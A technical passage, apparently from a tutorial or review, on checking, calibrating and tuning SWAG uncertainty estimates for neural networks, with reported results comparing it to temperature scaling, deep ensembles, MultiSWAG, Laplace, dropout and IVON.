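Several of these checks can use the number $N\lambda V$, where $V$ is SWAG's variance along a direction of length 1 and $\lambda$ is the curvature in the same direction. If the posterior is close to Gaussian and its covariance is $H^{-1}/N$, this number is 1 along every eigenvector of the Hessian. One can estimate the curvature by measuring the full training gradient a small distance either side of the SWA weights along the direction, then dividing the difference in the gradient's component along that direction by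 the distance between the two points. Both the gradient and $\lambda$ should include the weight penalty.

- **SGD has settled.** Compute the squared distance between pairs of snapshots and plot it against the number of epochs between them. It should level off. If it keeps rising, the weights are still drifting, so start the averaging phase later or run it for longer.
- **The snapshots lie in one basin that is close to a parabola.** Measure the training loss one and two standard deviations from the mean on both sides, along several of SWAG's main directions. On a parabola, doubling the distance quadruples the rise, and the two sides match. To rule out separate basins, also measure the loss halfway between distant snapshots.
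- **The noise has the right shape.** Project the gradients of a few thousand single examples onto eigenvectors of the Hessian with different curvatures, and compare their variances. Roughly equal variances favour the posterior's shape. If they grow with the curvature, expect SGD to be too wide in sharp directions and too narrow in flat ones. $N\lambda V$ will then also grow with the curvature.
- **The learning rate gives the right size.** If $N\lambda V$ is about the same in every direction but isn't 1, the shape is right and the size is wrong. A value of 5 calls for a rate about five times lower, or a covariance scale that is five times smaller. Also estimate the largest curvature and make sure that $\eta\lambda$ is well below $2(1+\beta)$.
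- **The batch order doesn't hide the spread.** Run a short stretch of the averaging phase with batches drawn with replacement, or save snapshots at random points within epochs, and compare the variances with those from the ends of ordinary epochs. If they are much larger in flat directions, use the new snapshots for the covariance.
- **The rank is high enough.** Save a few later snapshots without using them in the fit, and calculate how much of their squared distance from the mean lies in the directions covered by the deviation matrix. If most of it lies outside, try a larger $K$. This tests only whether SWAG captures SGD's movement. To look for posterior uncertainty that SGD missed, calculate $N\lambda V$ in some random directions too, where a value far below 1 means that SWAG is too narrow.

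## How to check the uncertainty and set its scale

A Gaussian can give useful predictions even if it differs from the posterior. The true posterior of a large network is unknown, but we can check the network's predicted probabilities against the right answers on data kept out of training. The same comparison can set the covariance scale $c$, which multiplies SWAG's covariance before sampling. Setting $c = 1$ gives the original formula, which halves both parts of the covariance.

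### What sampling does to a prediction

The Taylor expansion used earlier to compare weight averaging with ensembling also applies to SWAG's samples. Let $f(w)$ be the probability that the network gives to one class for one input, and let a sampled network have weights $\bar w + \delta$, where $\delta$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Over many samples the first-order term averages to zero, which leaves the second-order term, $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top \nabla^2 f(\bar w)\,\delta$. The average of $\delta^\top A\,\delta$ is $\operatorname{tr}(A\Sigma)$ for any fixed matrix $A$, so sampling shifts the mean prediction by

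$$\mathbb E[f(\bar w + \delta)] - f(\bar w) \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\left(\nabla^2 f(\bar w)\,\Sigma\right)$$

To see which way the shift goes, take a network that chooses between two classes and computes $f = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ from a raw score $z(w)$. The shift then splits into

$$\tfrac12\, f(1-f)(1-2f)\,v \;+\; \tfrac12\, f(1-f)\operatorname{tr}\left(\nabla^2 z\,\Sigma\right), \qquad v = \nabla z^\top \Sigma\, \nabla z$$

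Here $v$ is approximately the variance of the score across sampled networks. The term containing $v$ is negative when $f$ is above ½ and positive when it is below, so it moves the probability towards ½. The other term depends on how the score curves as the weights change, and can be positive or negative. If the score is close to linear over the range of the samples, that term is small and sampling makes the network less confident.

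Suppose the SWA network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for each of two pictures, one familiar and one unfamiliar. For the familiar picture, the sampled scores have a variance of 0.1, and the average probability falls only to 0.948. For the unfamiliar one, the variance is 1, and the formula lowers the probability to 0.929 (the exact average is 0.927). Temperature scaling would change both predictions equally, because it uses only the scores of a single network. SWAG's main potential advantage is that it can lower its confidence more for unfamiliar inputs, but this depends on the sampled networks disagreeing more about them.

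### What a wrong scale looks like

Multiplying the covariance by $c$ multiplies $v$ by $c$. Suppose a network gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 on every question in a two-class test but gets only 85% right. If the score is linear in the weights and its variance is 1 at $c = 1$, the exact averages are as follows.

| Covariance scale | Average confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the SWA network) | 0.95 | 0.493 |
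| 1 | 0.93 | 0.457 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.423 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.477 |

When the scale is too small, SWAG's predictions are almost the same as SWA's. The sampled networks agree even on questions they get wrong, and confidence stays above accuracy. When the scale is too large, confidence drops below accuracy and the NLL rises again. (The second-order formula also breaks down here. At a scale of 25 it predicts a confidence of 0.42.)

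In this example the chosen answer never changes, but in a real network a large scale also lowers accuracy. Near a minimum of the training loss, a sampled network's expected loss is higher than the SWA network's by $\tfrac{c}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$, so doubling the scale $c$ doubles this increase. If the samples' loss rises much faster than that as the scale grows, they are leaving the region where the loss is quadratic, and averaging their predictions may no longer make up for their errors.

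### A validation procedure

1. **Set data aside.** Keep a validation set for making choices and a test set for the final scores. For CIFAR, Maddox and colleagues tuned on the last 5,000 training images. The training data themselves won't do, because a network that has memorised its examples seems to deserve its confidence on them.
2. **Compare three predictors.** Measure accuracy and NLL for the last iterate of an ordinary run, for the SWA network, and for SWAG at a scale of 1. SWAG should lower SWA's NLL without losing much accuracy. If accuracy collapses, check the normalisation statistics before changing the scale.
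3. **Tune the learning rate of the averaging phase.** Each value needs its own averaging phase and changes both the mean and the covariance. A few values are usually all one can afford. Choose the one with the lowest validation NLL.
4. **Tune the covariance scale.** Try 0, ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, again by NLL. Use the same random draws each time and multiply the deviations from the mean by $\sqrt c$, so that the scales don't differ by chance. If the best value is at the end of the range, extend the range.
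5. **Fit a temperature to each predictor** on the validation data and compare the NLLs again.
6. **Plot confidence against accuracy.** Sort the validation predictions into bins by confidence and plot average confidence minus accuracy in each bin. If every point is above zero, try a larger scale, and if every point is below, try a smaller one. If some are well above and others well below, a single scale can't fix them all.
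7. **Freeze every setting,** then score the test set and at least one set of shifted data. Retuning on the shifted data would hide the failure that this step is meant to find.

Step 4 needs no new training, but the normalisation passes can make it slow. Five non-zero scales with 30 samples each take 150 passes through the training data, or the equivalent of 15 full passes if each one uses a random tenth of the data.

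A scale that suits one network may not suit another. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found the lowest NLL at scales of about ½ and 1, which supports the original formula for that network. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues found that the best scales for the Laplace approximation varied much more, from 0.022 for a Wide ResNet to 0.478 for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the best value fell from 6.8 to 2.0 when each sampled network was given a different random crop of the image. The random crops already add variation, so one should tune the scale with the prediction method one will use later.

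When there is no validation set, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set into random halves. They fit the temperature on one half, evaluate the model on the other, and swap the halves. They do this for five random splits and average the scores. One can choose the covariance scale the same way.

### Why a low calibration error can mislead

NLL is a better target for tuning than ECE. ECE depends on the bins, and it measures calibration only for the highest probability in each prediction. If a model gives one diagnosis a probability of 0.6, its ECE is the same however it divides the remaining 0.4 among the others, which matters if a doctor wants to know the second most likely diagnosis.

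ECE is also biased upwards. Even a perfectly calibrated model has small random gaps between confidence and accuracy, and ECE adds up their absolute values, so they can't cancel. For 10,000 predictions, all made with a confidence of 0.8 and split into 20 equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.014. The bias is smaller for a model that is nearly certain of most answers, so a small difference in ECE between two models is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

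Ashukha and colleagues also tested a refined version that includes every class and puts the same number of predictions into each bin. Its ranking of methods still changed with the number of bins and the cut-off for ignoring small probabilities.

Some studies instead measure how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Ashukha and colleagues object that two models make different mistakes, so each is scored on a different task, and a model that makes more obvious mistakes can get the better score. This problem doesn't arise when the task is detecting unfamiliar images, because the same images count as unfamiliar for every model.

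NLL can also mislead, because a badly chosen temperature can give a good model a poor score. Model B in the background section gave every answer a probability of 0.999 and was right nine times out of ten. Dividing its raw scores by a temperature of 3.14 turns every 0.999 into 0.9 and lowers its NLL from 0.692 to 0.325, the same as Model A's. Comparing the two models without that step would mostly measure an error that changing the temperature can correct. Ashukha and colleagues therefore compare methods only after setting each to its best temperature.

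Temperature scaling changed the results a good deal. On CIFAR-10, a single ordinary network with a fitted temperature came close to dropout, the Laplace approximation and a variational method on every network except VGG-16. Dropout here means switching off random units at prediction time and averaging the results. SWAG still clearly beat the single network. With 100 samples on CIFAR-100, it lowered the temperature-scaled NLL from 1.087 to 0.826 for VGG-16, from 0.817 to 0.667 for a 164-layer network and from 0.797 to 0.614 for a Wide ResNet. But the single networks were trained without SWA, so these gains include the benefit of averaging the weights.

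### The 2019 results on familiar images

The table gives the means over three runs for two of the CIFAR-100 networks that Maddox and colleagues tested.

| Method | Wide ResNet, ECE | Wide ResNet, NLL | PreResNet-164, ECE | PreResNet-164, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 0.0479 | 0.796 | 0.1012 | 0.947 |
| SWA | 0.0684 | 0.668 | 0.0700 | 0.737 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.0220 | 0.613 | 0.0175 | 0.677 |
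| Diagonal SWAG | 0.0322 | 0.615 | 0.0239 | 0.684 |
| SWAG | 0.0113 | 0.608 | 0.0587 | 0.660 |
| Laplace | 0.0379 | 0.769 | 0.0158 | 0.788 |

Averaging the weights of the Wide ResNet raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 82.4% and lowered its NLL, but made its calibration worse. Sampling from SWAG then reduced the ECE to a sixth of SWA's, close to the level that chance alone could produce. Weight averaging also increased the ECE of ResNet-152 on ImageNet, from 0.0478 to 0.0605, but reduced it in the other six combinations of network and dataset.

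On PreResNet-164, SWAG's ECE of 0.0587 was far worse than that of its diagonal version or the Laplace approximation. Yet SWAG had the lowest NLL of all the methods in the table, while Laplace had a higher NLL than SWA and was less accurate than SWAG (78.5% against 79.9%). The ECE comparison was uneven because Maddox and colleagues tuned the Laplace scale on validation data for every network but left SWAG's at 1. The plot in step 6 can show whether SWAG needed a larger or smaller scale here, which ECE can't because it has no sign.

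Temperature scaling usually brought SWA close to SWAG with much less computation. For the Wide ResNet, it brought SWA's NLL to within 0.006 of SWAG's, using one network instead of 30. For PreResNet-164, the difference of 0.017 was smaller than the variation between runs of the temperature-scaled network. On ImageNet, SWAG's NLL was lower by 0.006 for DenseNet-161 and 0.002 for ResNet-152, but temperature-scaled SWA had the lower ECE for both networks. VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 was the exception, with an NLL of 0.948 for SWAG and 1.039 for temperature-scaled SWA.

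For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, sampling didn't help. SWA had an NLL of 0.1075 and an ECE of 0.0087, and SWAG had 0.1122 and 0.0088. When the SWA network is already this well calibrated, softening its predictions further is more likely to make them worse, and a tuned scale may well be close to zero.

### The 2019 results on unfamiliar images

Images from another source are a harder test. Maddox and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them, without retraining, on STL-10, a set of photographs with nearly the same classes. All three networks became badly overconfident. The table gives their ECEs.

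| Network | Ordinary SGD | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.215 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.146 |
| PreResNet-164 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.102 |

Temperature scaling hardly helped on STL-10 because the temperature was chosen on CIFAR-10, where the Wide ResNet needed almost no correction. The scaled network was still far too confident. SWAG reduced the calibration error by 28% to 36% compared with SWA. It also lowered the NLL, from 1.355 to 0.971 for PreResNet-164. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, so the improvement came from better probabilities rather than more correct predictions.

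This result favours SWAG, but SWAG's predictions on STL-10 were still poorly calibrated. The Wide ResNet's ECE was more than ten times as high there as on CIFAR-10. Part of the error was unavoidable, because STL-10 contains monkeys and CIFAR-10 doesn't, so the networks got every monkey wrong. It is also unclear how much of SWAG's gain came from its sampled networks disagreeing about unfamiliar images and how much from lower confidence in every prediction. A stricter test would use a temperature to lower SWA's confidence on CIFAR-10 to SWAG's level, then compare the two on STL-10.

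Maddox and colleagues also tested a network on classes it had never seen. They trained a Wide ResNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured the entropy of its predictions on all ten. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when the classes are equally likely, so it should be higher for the unseen classes. They binned the entropies for seen and unseen classes and computed a symmetrised KL divergence between the two histograms, which is larger when they are better separated.

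| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| Ordinary SGD | 3.14 |
| Dropout | 3.04 |
| SGD with temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| Diagonal SWAG | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

SWAG scored almost twice as high as SWA but only 0.17 higher than ordinary SGD. Averaging the weights had made the unseen classes much harder to recognise, and sampling slightly more than made up for that loss. Anyone who deploys an SWA network without sampling should therefore check whether it has become worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

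SWAG's lead over SGD is too small to rely on because the score is very sensitive to nearly empty bins, which the group filled with a constant of 0.0000001. If that constant is added to each bin's share of the images, a bin that holds 1.5% of the familiar images and none of the unfamiliar ones adds 0.18 to the score, which is more than SWAG's lead. A more reliable measure, which needs no bins, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image has a higher entropy than a random familiar one.

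### Tests from 2026

According to Gillis and Trappenberg, a model's calibration on familiar data does little to predict its calibration after the data shifts. In their survey, they rate SWAG as moderate at detecting unfamiliar inputs, better than a single network's confidence but worse than deep ensembles, because all its samples come from one basin.

The newest detailed test of single SWAG fits is in Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, which proposes a rival method. The test includes 72-hour forecasts from ClimaX, a weather model with 108 million weights. These forecasts predict the 500-hectopascal geopotential, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. The group fitted SWAG only to small added matrices, called adapters, and left the original weight matrices fixed. They tried seven covariance scales,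 and the table gives the validation results for four. Coverage is the share of true values inside the 95% interval, and errors and widths are in m²/s².

| Covariance scale | Root-mean-square error | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265.7 | 8.9% | 47 |
| 4 | 265.0 | 17.0% | 89 |
| 16 | 263.9 | 32.0% | 171 |
| 64 | 267.4 | 60.4% | 380 |

Even a scale of 64 was too small for good coverage, but its forecasts were less accurate than those at a scale of 16. If forecast errors are roughly Gaussian, a 95% interval needs a width of about 1,050. The width grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt c$, so a width of 1,050 would take a scale of nearly 500, which would probably make the forecasts much worse.

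Yadav and colleagues conclude that SWAG's narrow intervals aren't a result of poor tuning. A more likely cause is that each sample was a single forecast with no allowance for noise in the data, so the intervals covered only uncertainty about the adapters.

The group's regression tests fit this explanation. SWAG's 90% intervals covered 96% of the true values for the resistance of yacht hulls, where the errors were small, but only 26% for wine quality, where the errors were large. In the 2019 regression tests, where each network also predicted a variance for the noise, SWAG's 95% intervals covered between 90% and 97% of the true values on all six datasets. Both sets of tests used data on the output of a power plant, and coverage there was 96% in 2019 and 31% in 2026. The networks also differed, but the missing noise term is the most likely cause. Before raising the scale of a regression model,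 one should therefore check that its total variance includes noise in the data.

Stretching the sampled forecasts around their mean worked better than enlarging the covariance of the weights. Yadav and colleagues fitted a single stretching factor on a year of weather data kept out of training. They measured calibration by a distance that is 0 when the true value is equally likely to take any rank among the samples. With their 19 samples per forecast, the distance is 0.225 when the true value always falls outside the samples, equally often above and below. Stretching reduced SWAG's distance from 0.225 to 0.068 without changing the mean forecast.

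The correction also worked about as well on a season missing from the calibration data. The group refitted the factor without the summer months and then tested it on summer forecasts. The distance was 0.0619, against 0.0622 with a factor fitted on the whole year, and the results for winter were just as close. This was a mild shift, though, because the model had been trained on every season.

In a harder test, Yadav and colleagues also removed part of the input range from training. For each of 61 features across eight regression datasets, they held out the rows with the highest values of that feature, about 10% of the data, then retrained the models and fitted the stretching factor on the remaining data. SWAG's 90% intervals covered between 90% and 92% of the held-out values on four datasets, but 79% on concrete strength, 71% on yacht resistance and 69% on a naval dataset.

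Coverage was only 12% on the energy use of buildings. Stretching barely helped, reducing the distance from 0.475 to 0.467. A distance that large means nearly all the true values fell on the same side of the samples. The predictions were therefore far off in one direction, and no reasonable covariance scale would have corrected them. Of the three other single-network methods that the group stretched in the same way, two did almost as badly, with coverage of 19% and 20%, and the third reached 62%.

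## Comparison with independent ensembles and other methods

SWAG samples networks from only one basin. Independently trained networks usually end in different basins, so their predictions can differ on an input for which every SWAG sample gives the same wrong answer.

### What one basin leaves out

Suppose a network was trained without any images of lynxes. Given a photograph of a lynx, three of its SWAG samples assign the class "cat" probabilities of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.91, while a network from another training run assigns it 0.30. Drawing a thousand more samples from the first network's basin would leave the samples' average near 0.93.

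We can extend the earlier formula for the number of samples to several runs. Let the probability of the correct answer have mean $p$ over all basins. Let $\tau_b^2$ be its variance between basins and $\tau_w^2$ its variance within one. Averaging $S$ samples from each of $J$ runs then raises the expected NLL above $-\log p$ by about

$$\frac{1}{2p^2}\left(\frac{\tau_b^2}{J} + \frac{\tau_w^2}{JS}\right)$$

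Drawing more samples per run reduces only the second term. In the table, $p = 0.6$, $\tau_b = 0.2$ and $\tau_w = 0.1$, and a plain network counts as one draw from its basin.

| Training runs | Penalty, plain networks | Penalty, many samples per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.0035 | 0.0028 |

Five plain networks do much better here than any number of samples from one basin. Sampling within basins always removes a fifth of the penalty, but with 20 runs the penalty is already very small.

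Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that the predictions of real networks vary little within a basin and a lot between basins. They conclude that a method needs to estimate the averaged prediction well, but its samples needn't follow the posterior closely. On this view, a deep ensemble is an approximate Bayesian model average in which one network represents each basin.

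### MultiSWAG

Wilson and Izmailov's own method, MultiSWAG, trains $J$ networks independently, fits a SWAG Gaussian to each, and mixes the Gaussians in equal shares:

$$q(w) = \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathcal N\left(w;\ \bar w_j,\ \Sigma_j\right)$$

Here $\bar w_j$ and $\Sigma_j$ are the SWA mean and SWAG covariance of run $j$. MultiSWAG predicts by drawing $S$ networks from each Gaussian and averaging all $JS$ sets of probabilities. If the averaging phase fits within the normal training time, MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than a deep ensemble. Prediction is slower because, with ten runs and 20 samples from each, every input needs 200 forward passes instead of ten.

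MultiSWA, a variant that takes less compute, averages the predictions of the $J$ SWA networks without drawing samples. It takes the same compute as a deep ensemble at prediction time.

Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG and MultiSWA on CIFAR-10 images damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. They used a 20-layer residual network and drew 20 samples from each SWAG fit. On heavily damaged images, MultiSWAG had a clearly lower NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs. On lightly damaged images, it helped mainly when there were only a few runs. MultiSWA also usually beat the deep ensemble, so some of MultiSWAG's gain came from averaging the weights rather than from sampling around the average.

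Their other main result concerns double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger. They trained 18-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, with the original labels and with 20% of the labels shuffled. Ordinary SGD showed double descent, most strongly with shuffled labels. A single SWAG fit reduced it, and MultiSWAG removed it, so wider networks were always better. They compared MultiSWAG only with single networks and single SWAG fits, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a plain ensemble would have reduced double descent.

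### The comparisons of 2019 and 2020

The first results made a single SWAG fit look like a bargain. Maddox and colleagues compared it with deep ensembles of a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Three plain networks | 3 | 0.6922 |
| One SWAG fit | 1 | 0.6595 |
| Five plain networks | 5 | 0.6478 |
| Three SWAG fits | 3 | 0.6178 |

One SWAG fit had a lower NLL than an ensemble of three plain networks and came close to an ensemble of five. But the three-network ensemble was more accurate (82.1% against about 79.9% for SWAG), so its higher NLL must come from poorly calibrated probabilities. A fitted temperature might have corrected much of this miscalibration.

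Ashukha and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with a fitted temperature for every method. They expressed the results as a *deep ensemble equivalent*, the number of independently trained networks whose ensemble reaches the same NLL. They interpolated between whole numbers of networks to get fractional values. The same interpolation gives SWAG an equivalent of about 4.5 networks on the 2019 figures, which had no fitted temperature.

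The table gives the scores on CIFAR-100 for 100 samples from each method.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-164 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 28.2 | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 26.8 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| SWAG | 5.9 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Variational training | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Dropout | 1.1 | – | 1.5 |
| Laplace | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

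On CIFAR-10, SWAG's scores were lower, between 2.0 and 4.6. Overall, 100 SWAG samples performed as well as two to six independent networks, well ahead of the Laplace approximation, dropout and variational training. Deep ensembles do much better when prediction time is the limit. With only ten samples on CIFAR-100, SWAG matched between 2.2 and 4.2 networks, whereas a deep ensemble using ten forward passes scores ten by definition.

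The two methods at the top of the table each use one long run with a cyclical learning rate, which seems to move the weights from one basin to another. A snapshot ensemble saves one network at the end of each 40-epoch cycle. Cyclical Langevin sampling saves three networks per 50-epoch cycle and adds random noise to the gradients near the end of the cycle.

These methods need very different amounts of training. A hundred Langevin samples take about 1,700 epochs, equivalent to four to six ordinary runs, and performed as well as a deep ensemble of 13 to 28 networks. A hundred snapshots take 4,000 epochs. For ResNet-164, that is as much training as 13 ordinary runs, but the snapshots only matched a deep ensemble of six networks. Ashukha and colleagues warn that such methods can waste training time if the learning rate or cycle length is badly chosen. Even when they work well, prediction can take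 up to 25 times as much computation as with a deep ensemble of the same quality.

These scores probably flatter SWAG a little, because the networks in the deep ensembles didn't have the benefit of SWA.

Ashukha and colleagues also found a strong baseline that needs no extra training. They ran a single ResNet-50 on 50 random crops of each ImageNet image and averaged the predictions. With a fitted temperature, this lowered its NLL from 0.938 to 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten networks each given only the central crop. They didn't test SWAG on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, where the images are tiny, random crops and flips helped less, lowering a single Wide ResNet's NLL from 0.797 to 0.738, while SWAG reached 0.614.

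### Adding SWAG to large ensembles

Jordahn and colleagues found in 2025 that combining SWAG with ensembling works better than either method alone only for small ensembles, even though each method improves on a single network.

They trained each of five models 30 times from different starting weights. Three were Wide ResNets, two for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. The fourth was a small language network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), and the fifth was a graph network that predicts the energy of molecules (QM9). They then fitted three approximations to every network: SWAG, last-layer Laplace, and a version of Laplace that transforms the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. They built 30 random ensembles of each size from 2 to 20 and drew 200 samples in total from each.

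The table shows each method's average rank by log predictive density, which is the negative of the NLL. A rank of 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Networks in the ensemble | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Flexible Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
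| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

With a single network, SWAG performed best and the plain network worst. With five networks, the leading methods performed similarly, and with ten or more, the plain ensemble performed best.

Ranks hide the size of the differences, so here are the NLLs behind them. (For QM9 they are negative because the network predicts a continuous quantity, whose probability density can exceed 1.)

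| Data and network | Plain, 1 | SWAG, 1 | Plain, 20 | SWA, 20 | SWAG, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Wide ResNet | 0.222 | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10, large Wide ResNet | 0.215 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.127 |
| CIFAR-100, small Wide ResNet | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 |
| SST-2, language network | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
| QM9, graph network | −3.091 | −3.152 | −3.356 | −3.424 | −3.382 |

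SWAG improved a single image network by a large margin. With 20 networks, it did slightly worse than the plain ensemble on images but still did better on the molecules. The observed variation between the ensembles of 20 understates the true variation, because any two sets of 20 drawn from the same 30 networks share at least ten.

The SWA column shows that some of SWAG's gain came from moving to the SWA mean. On three of the five models, ensembles of SWA networks, which use no sampling, beat SWAG ensembles of the same size, so sampling around the mean made the results worse in those cases.

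#### What the extra training would have bought

SWAG had more training than the plain networks in this experiment. The small Wide ResNets trained for 100 epochs, and SWAG added another 100, enough to train a second network. An ensemble of two plain networks had an NLL of 0.885 on CIFAR-100 and 0.175 on CIFAR-10, both better than a single SWAG fit. For the large Wide ResNet, SWAG added only 25 epochs to the initial 200. A single SWAG fit had an NLL of 0.146, compared with 0.161 for an ensemble of two plain networks and 0.134 for an ensemble of five.

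These counts don't include tuning. Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 learning rates for the averaging phase of every image and language network, and 30 for every graph network. This search could be shortened in practice, but a plain ensemble doesn't need it.

#### Looking for the cause

Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. Scores had levelled off by 200 samples. Spreading the samples evenly over the networks was slightly better than drawing them at random, except for SWAG on the film reviews. They also used validation data to set each network's weight in the CIFAR ensembles, and the resulting weights were almost exactly equal.

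Shrinking the covariance by multiplying it by a constant below 1 nearly always improved the score for the small Wide ResNets. The constants tested ranged from 0.001 to 1, and the smallest effectively turns SWAG into SWA. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate scale beat both the plain ensemble and the unshrunk SWAG ensemble, especially with five or ten networks. (One sentence of the paper lists SWAG with five networks on CIFAR-10 as the exception where shrinking didn't help, but two other passages count it among the clearest gains.) The scales were compared on the test data, so the best one looks slightly better than it would if chosen in advance.

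The combined ensembles probably need a smaller scale because each fit was tuned on its own, and averaging well-calibrated networks makes their predictions too cautious. For example, three networks might each give their chosen answer a probability of 0.8 on yes-or-no questions, be right 80% of the time, and make independent mistakes. Their averaged prediction is then right 89.6% of the time, but its average confidence is only 0.70. This effect is smaller for overconfident networks, because some of the drop in confidence corrects their initial excess.

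The CIFAR-100 results fit this account. A single SWAG fit had an accuracy of 74.4% and an ECE of 0.020, so its average confidence was at most 76.4%. Averaging predictions can't raise average confidence, but an ensemble of 20 fits had an accuracy of 79.4%, so it was underconfident by at least three percentage points. Its ECE rose to 0.079, compared with 0.049 for the plain ensemble, even though the SWAG ensemble was slightly more accurate. A single temperature fitted to the whole ensemble might remove SWAG's disadvantage on this dataset.

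Jordahn and colleagues suggest separate tuning as one explanation and offer several others:

- SWAG and Laplace are crude. Both assume a Gaussian, and the last-layer version ignores uncertainty in the rest of the network.
- The prior over the weights may be a poor one, in which case even an exact posterior would predict badly.
- The Gaussians depend on how the network is parametrised. Rescaling two layers, as in Dinh and colleagues' argument about flatness, leaves the predictions unchanged, but a Gaussian fitted afterwards can give different samples.

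They didn't test these three against each other. The formula for several runs predicts that SWAG's advantage shrinks as runs are added, but not that it becomes a loss. A loss requires an error that all the fits share, because adding runs can't average such an error away. Excess caution and the three on the list are all errors of this kind.

#### Unfamiliar data

Jordahn and colleagues also measured how well each ensemble distinguished familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a CIFAR network. Small ensembles with SWAG or Laplace did better than plain ensembles, both at this task and on familiar data. With 10 and 20 networks, they still detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better, but their probabilities on familiar data were worse than those of plain ensembles. The best method for detection depended on the dataset and the network. On the molecules,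 an ensemble of SWA networks beat SWAG.

A model that is less confident on every input does worse on familiar data, so adding SWAG to a large ensemble is worthwhile only if detecting unusual inputs matters more than that loss. Wilson and Izmailov's gains on damaged images are consistent with this, since they were largest on the most badly damaged images.

### Other ways to use one training run

The remaining methods also start from a single training run. The table compares their resource requirements, where $K$ is SWAG's rank and $S$ is the number of samples. The NLLs are from Jordahn and colleagues, for the small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and the large one on CIFAR-10.

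| Method | Training | Storage, in networks | Passes per input | NLL, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 run | 1 | 1 | 1.022 | 0.215 |
| SWAG | 1 run and an averaging phase | $K+2$ | $S$ | 0.960 | 0.146 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 run and a short fit | 1, plus a covariance for the last layer | 1, plus $S$ through the last layer | 0.997 | 0.187 |
| Dropout | 1 run | 1 | $S$ | 0.942 | 0.153 |
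| IVON | 1 run | about 2 | $S$ | 0.953 | 0.225 |
| Five plain networks | 5 runs | 5 | 5 | 0.799 | 0.134 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | over 60 million epochs for some chains | 1 per sample | 1 per sample | – | – |

*Last-layer Laplace* is the easiest to add to a finished network and needs the least compute at prediction time, because every sample shares the same pass through the earlier layers. Its covariance matrix can still be large. A last layer with 256 inputs and 100 classes has 25,700 weights, so the full matrix has 660 million entries. Jordahn and colleagues kept only the diagonal for their largest image network and the language network. Laplace improved the single image networks less than SWAG did, and it did not improve results on the film reviews.

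*Dropout* did as well as SWAG for single networks in Jordahn and colleagues' comparison, where both had an average rank of 2.8 among ten methods over all the datasets. This seems to contradict Ashukha and colleagues, who found dropout barely better than a single network, but Jordahn and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model and scored the models without fitting a temperature. On CIFAR-100, dropout cut the ECE from 0.066 to 0.018 but slightly lowered accuracy, from 73.6% to 73.3%. Fitting a temperature would have given the plain network much of the same improvement in calibration. SWAG also raised accuracy, to 74.4%.

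*IVON* (improved variational online Newton) is a recent form of variational training, which looks for a Gaussian whose samples fit the data without straying too far from the prior. It learns a mean and a variance for every weight during training. IVON matched SWAG on the small Wide ResNets, but it did worse than a plain network on the large one and on the film reviews, and it failed to converge on the molecule data. Jordahn and colleagues used the recommended settings and suspect that more tuning would help. Testing each new setting for IVON takes a full training run, while SWAG can reuse a finished network.

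#### Monte Carlo references

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to sampling the true posterior. It repeatedly gives the weights a random push and simulates how they would roll across the loss surface, computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step. After each simulation, it uses a test to accept or reject the new weights, and in the long run the samples follow the posterior.

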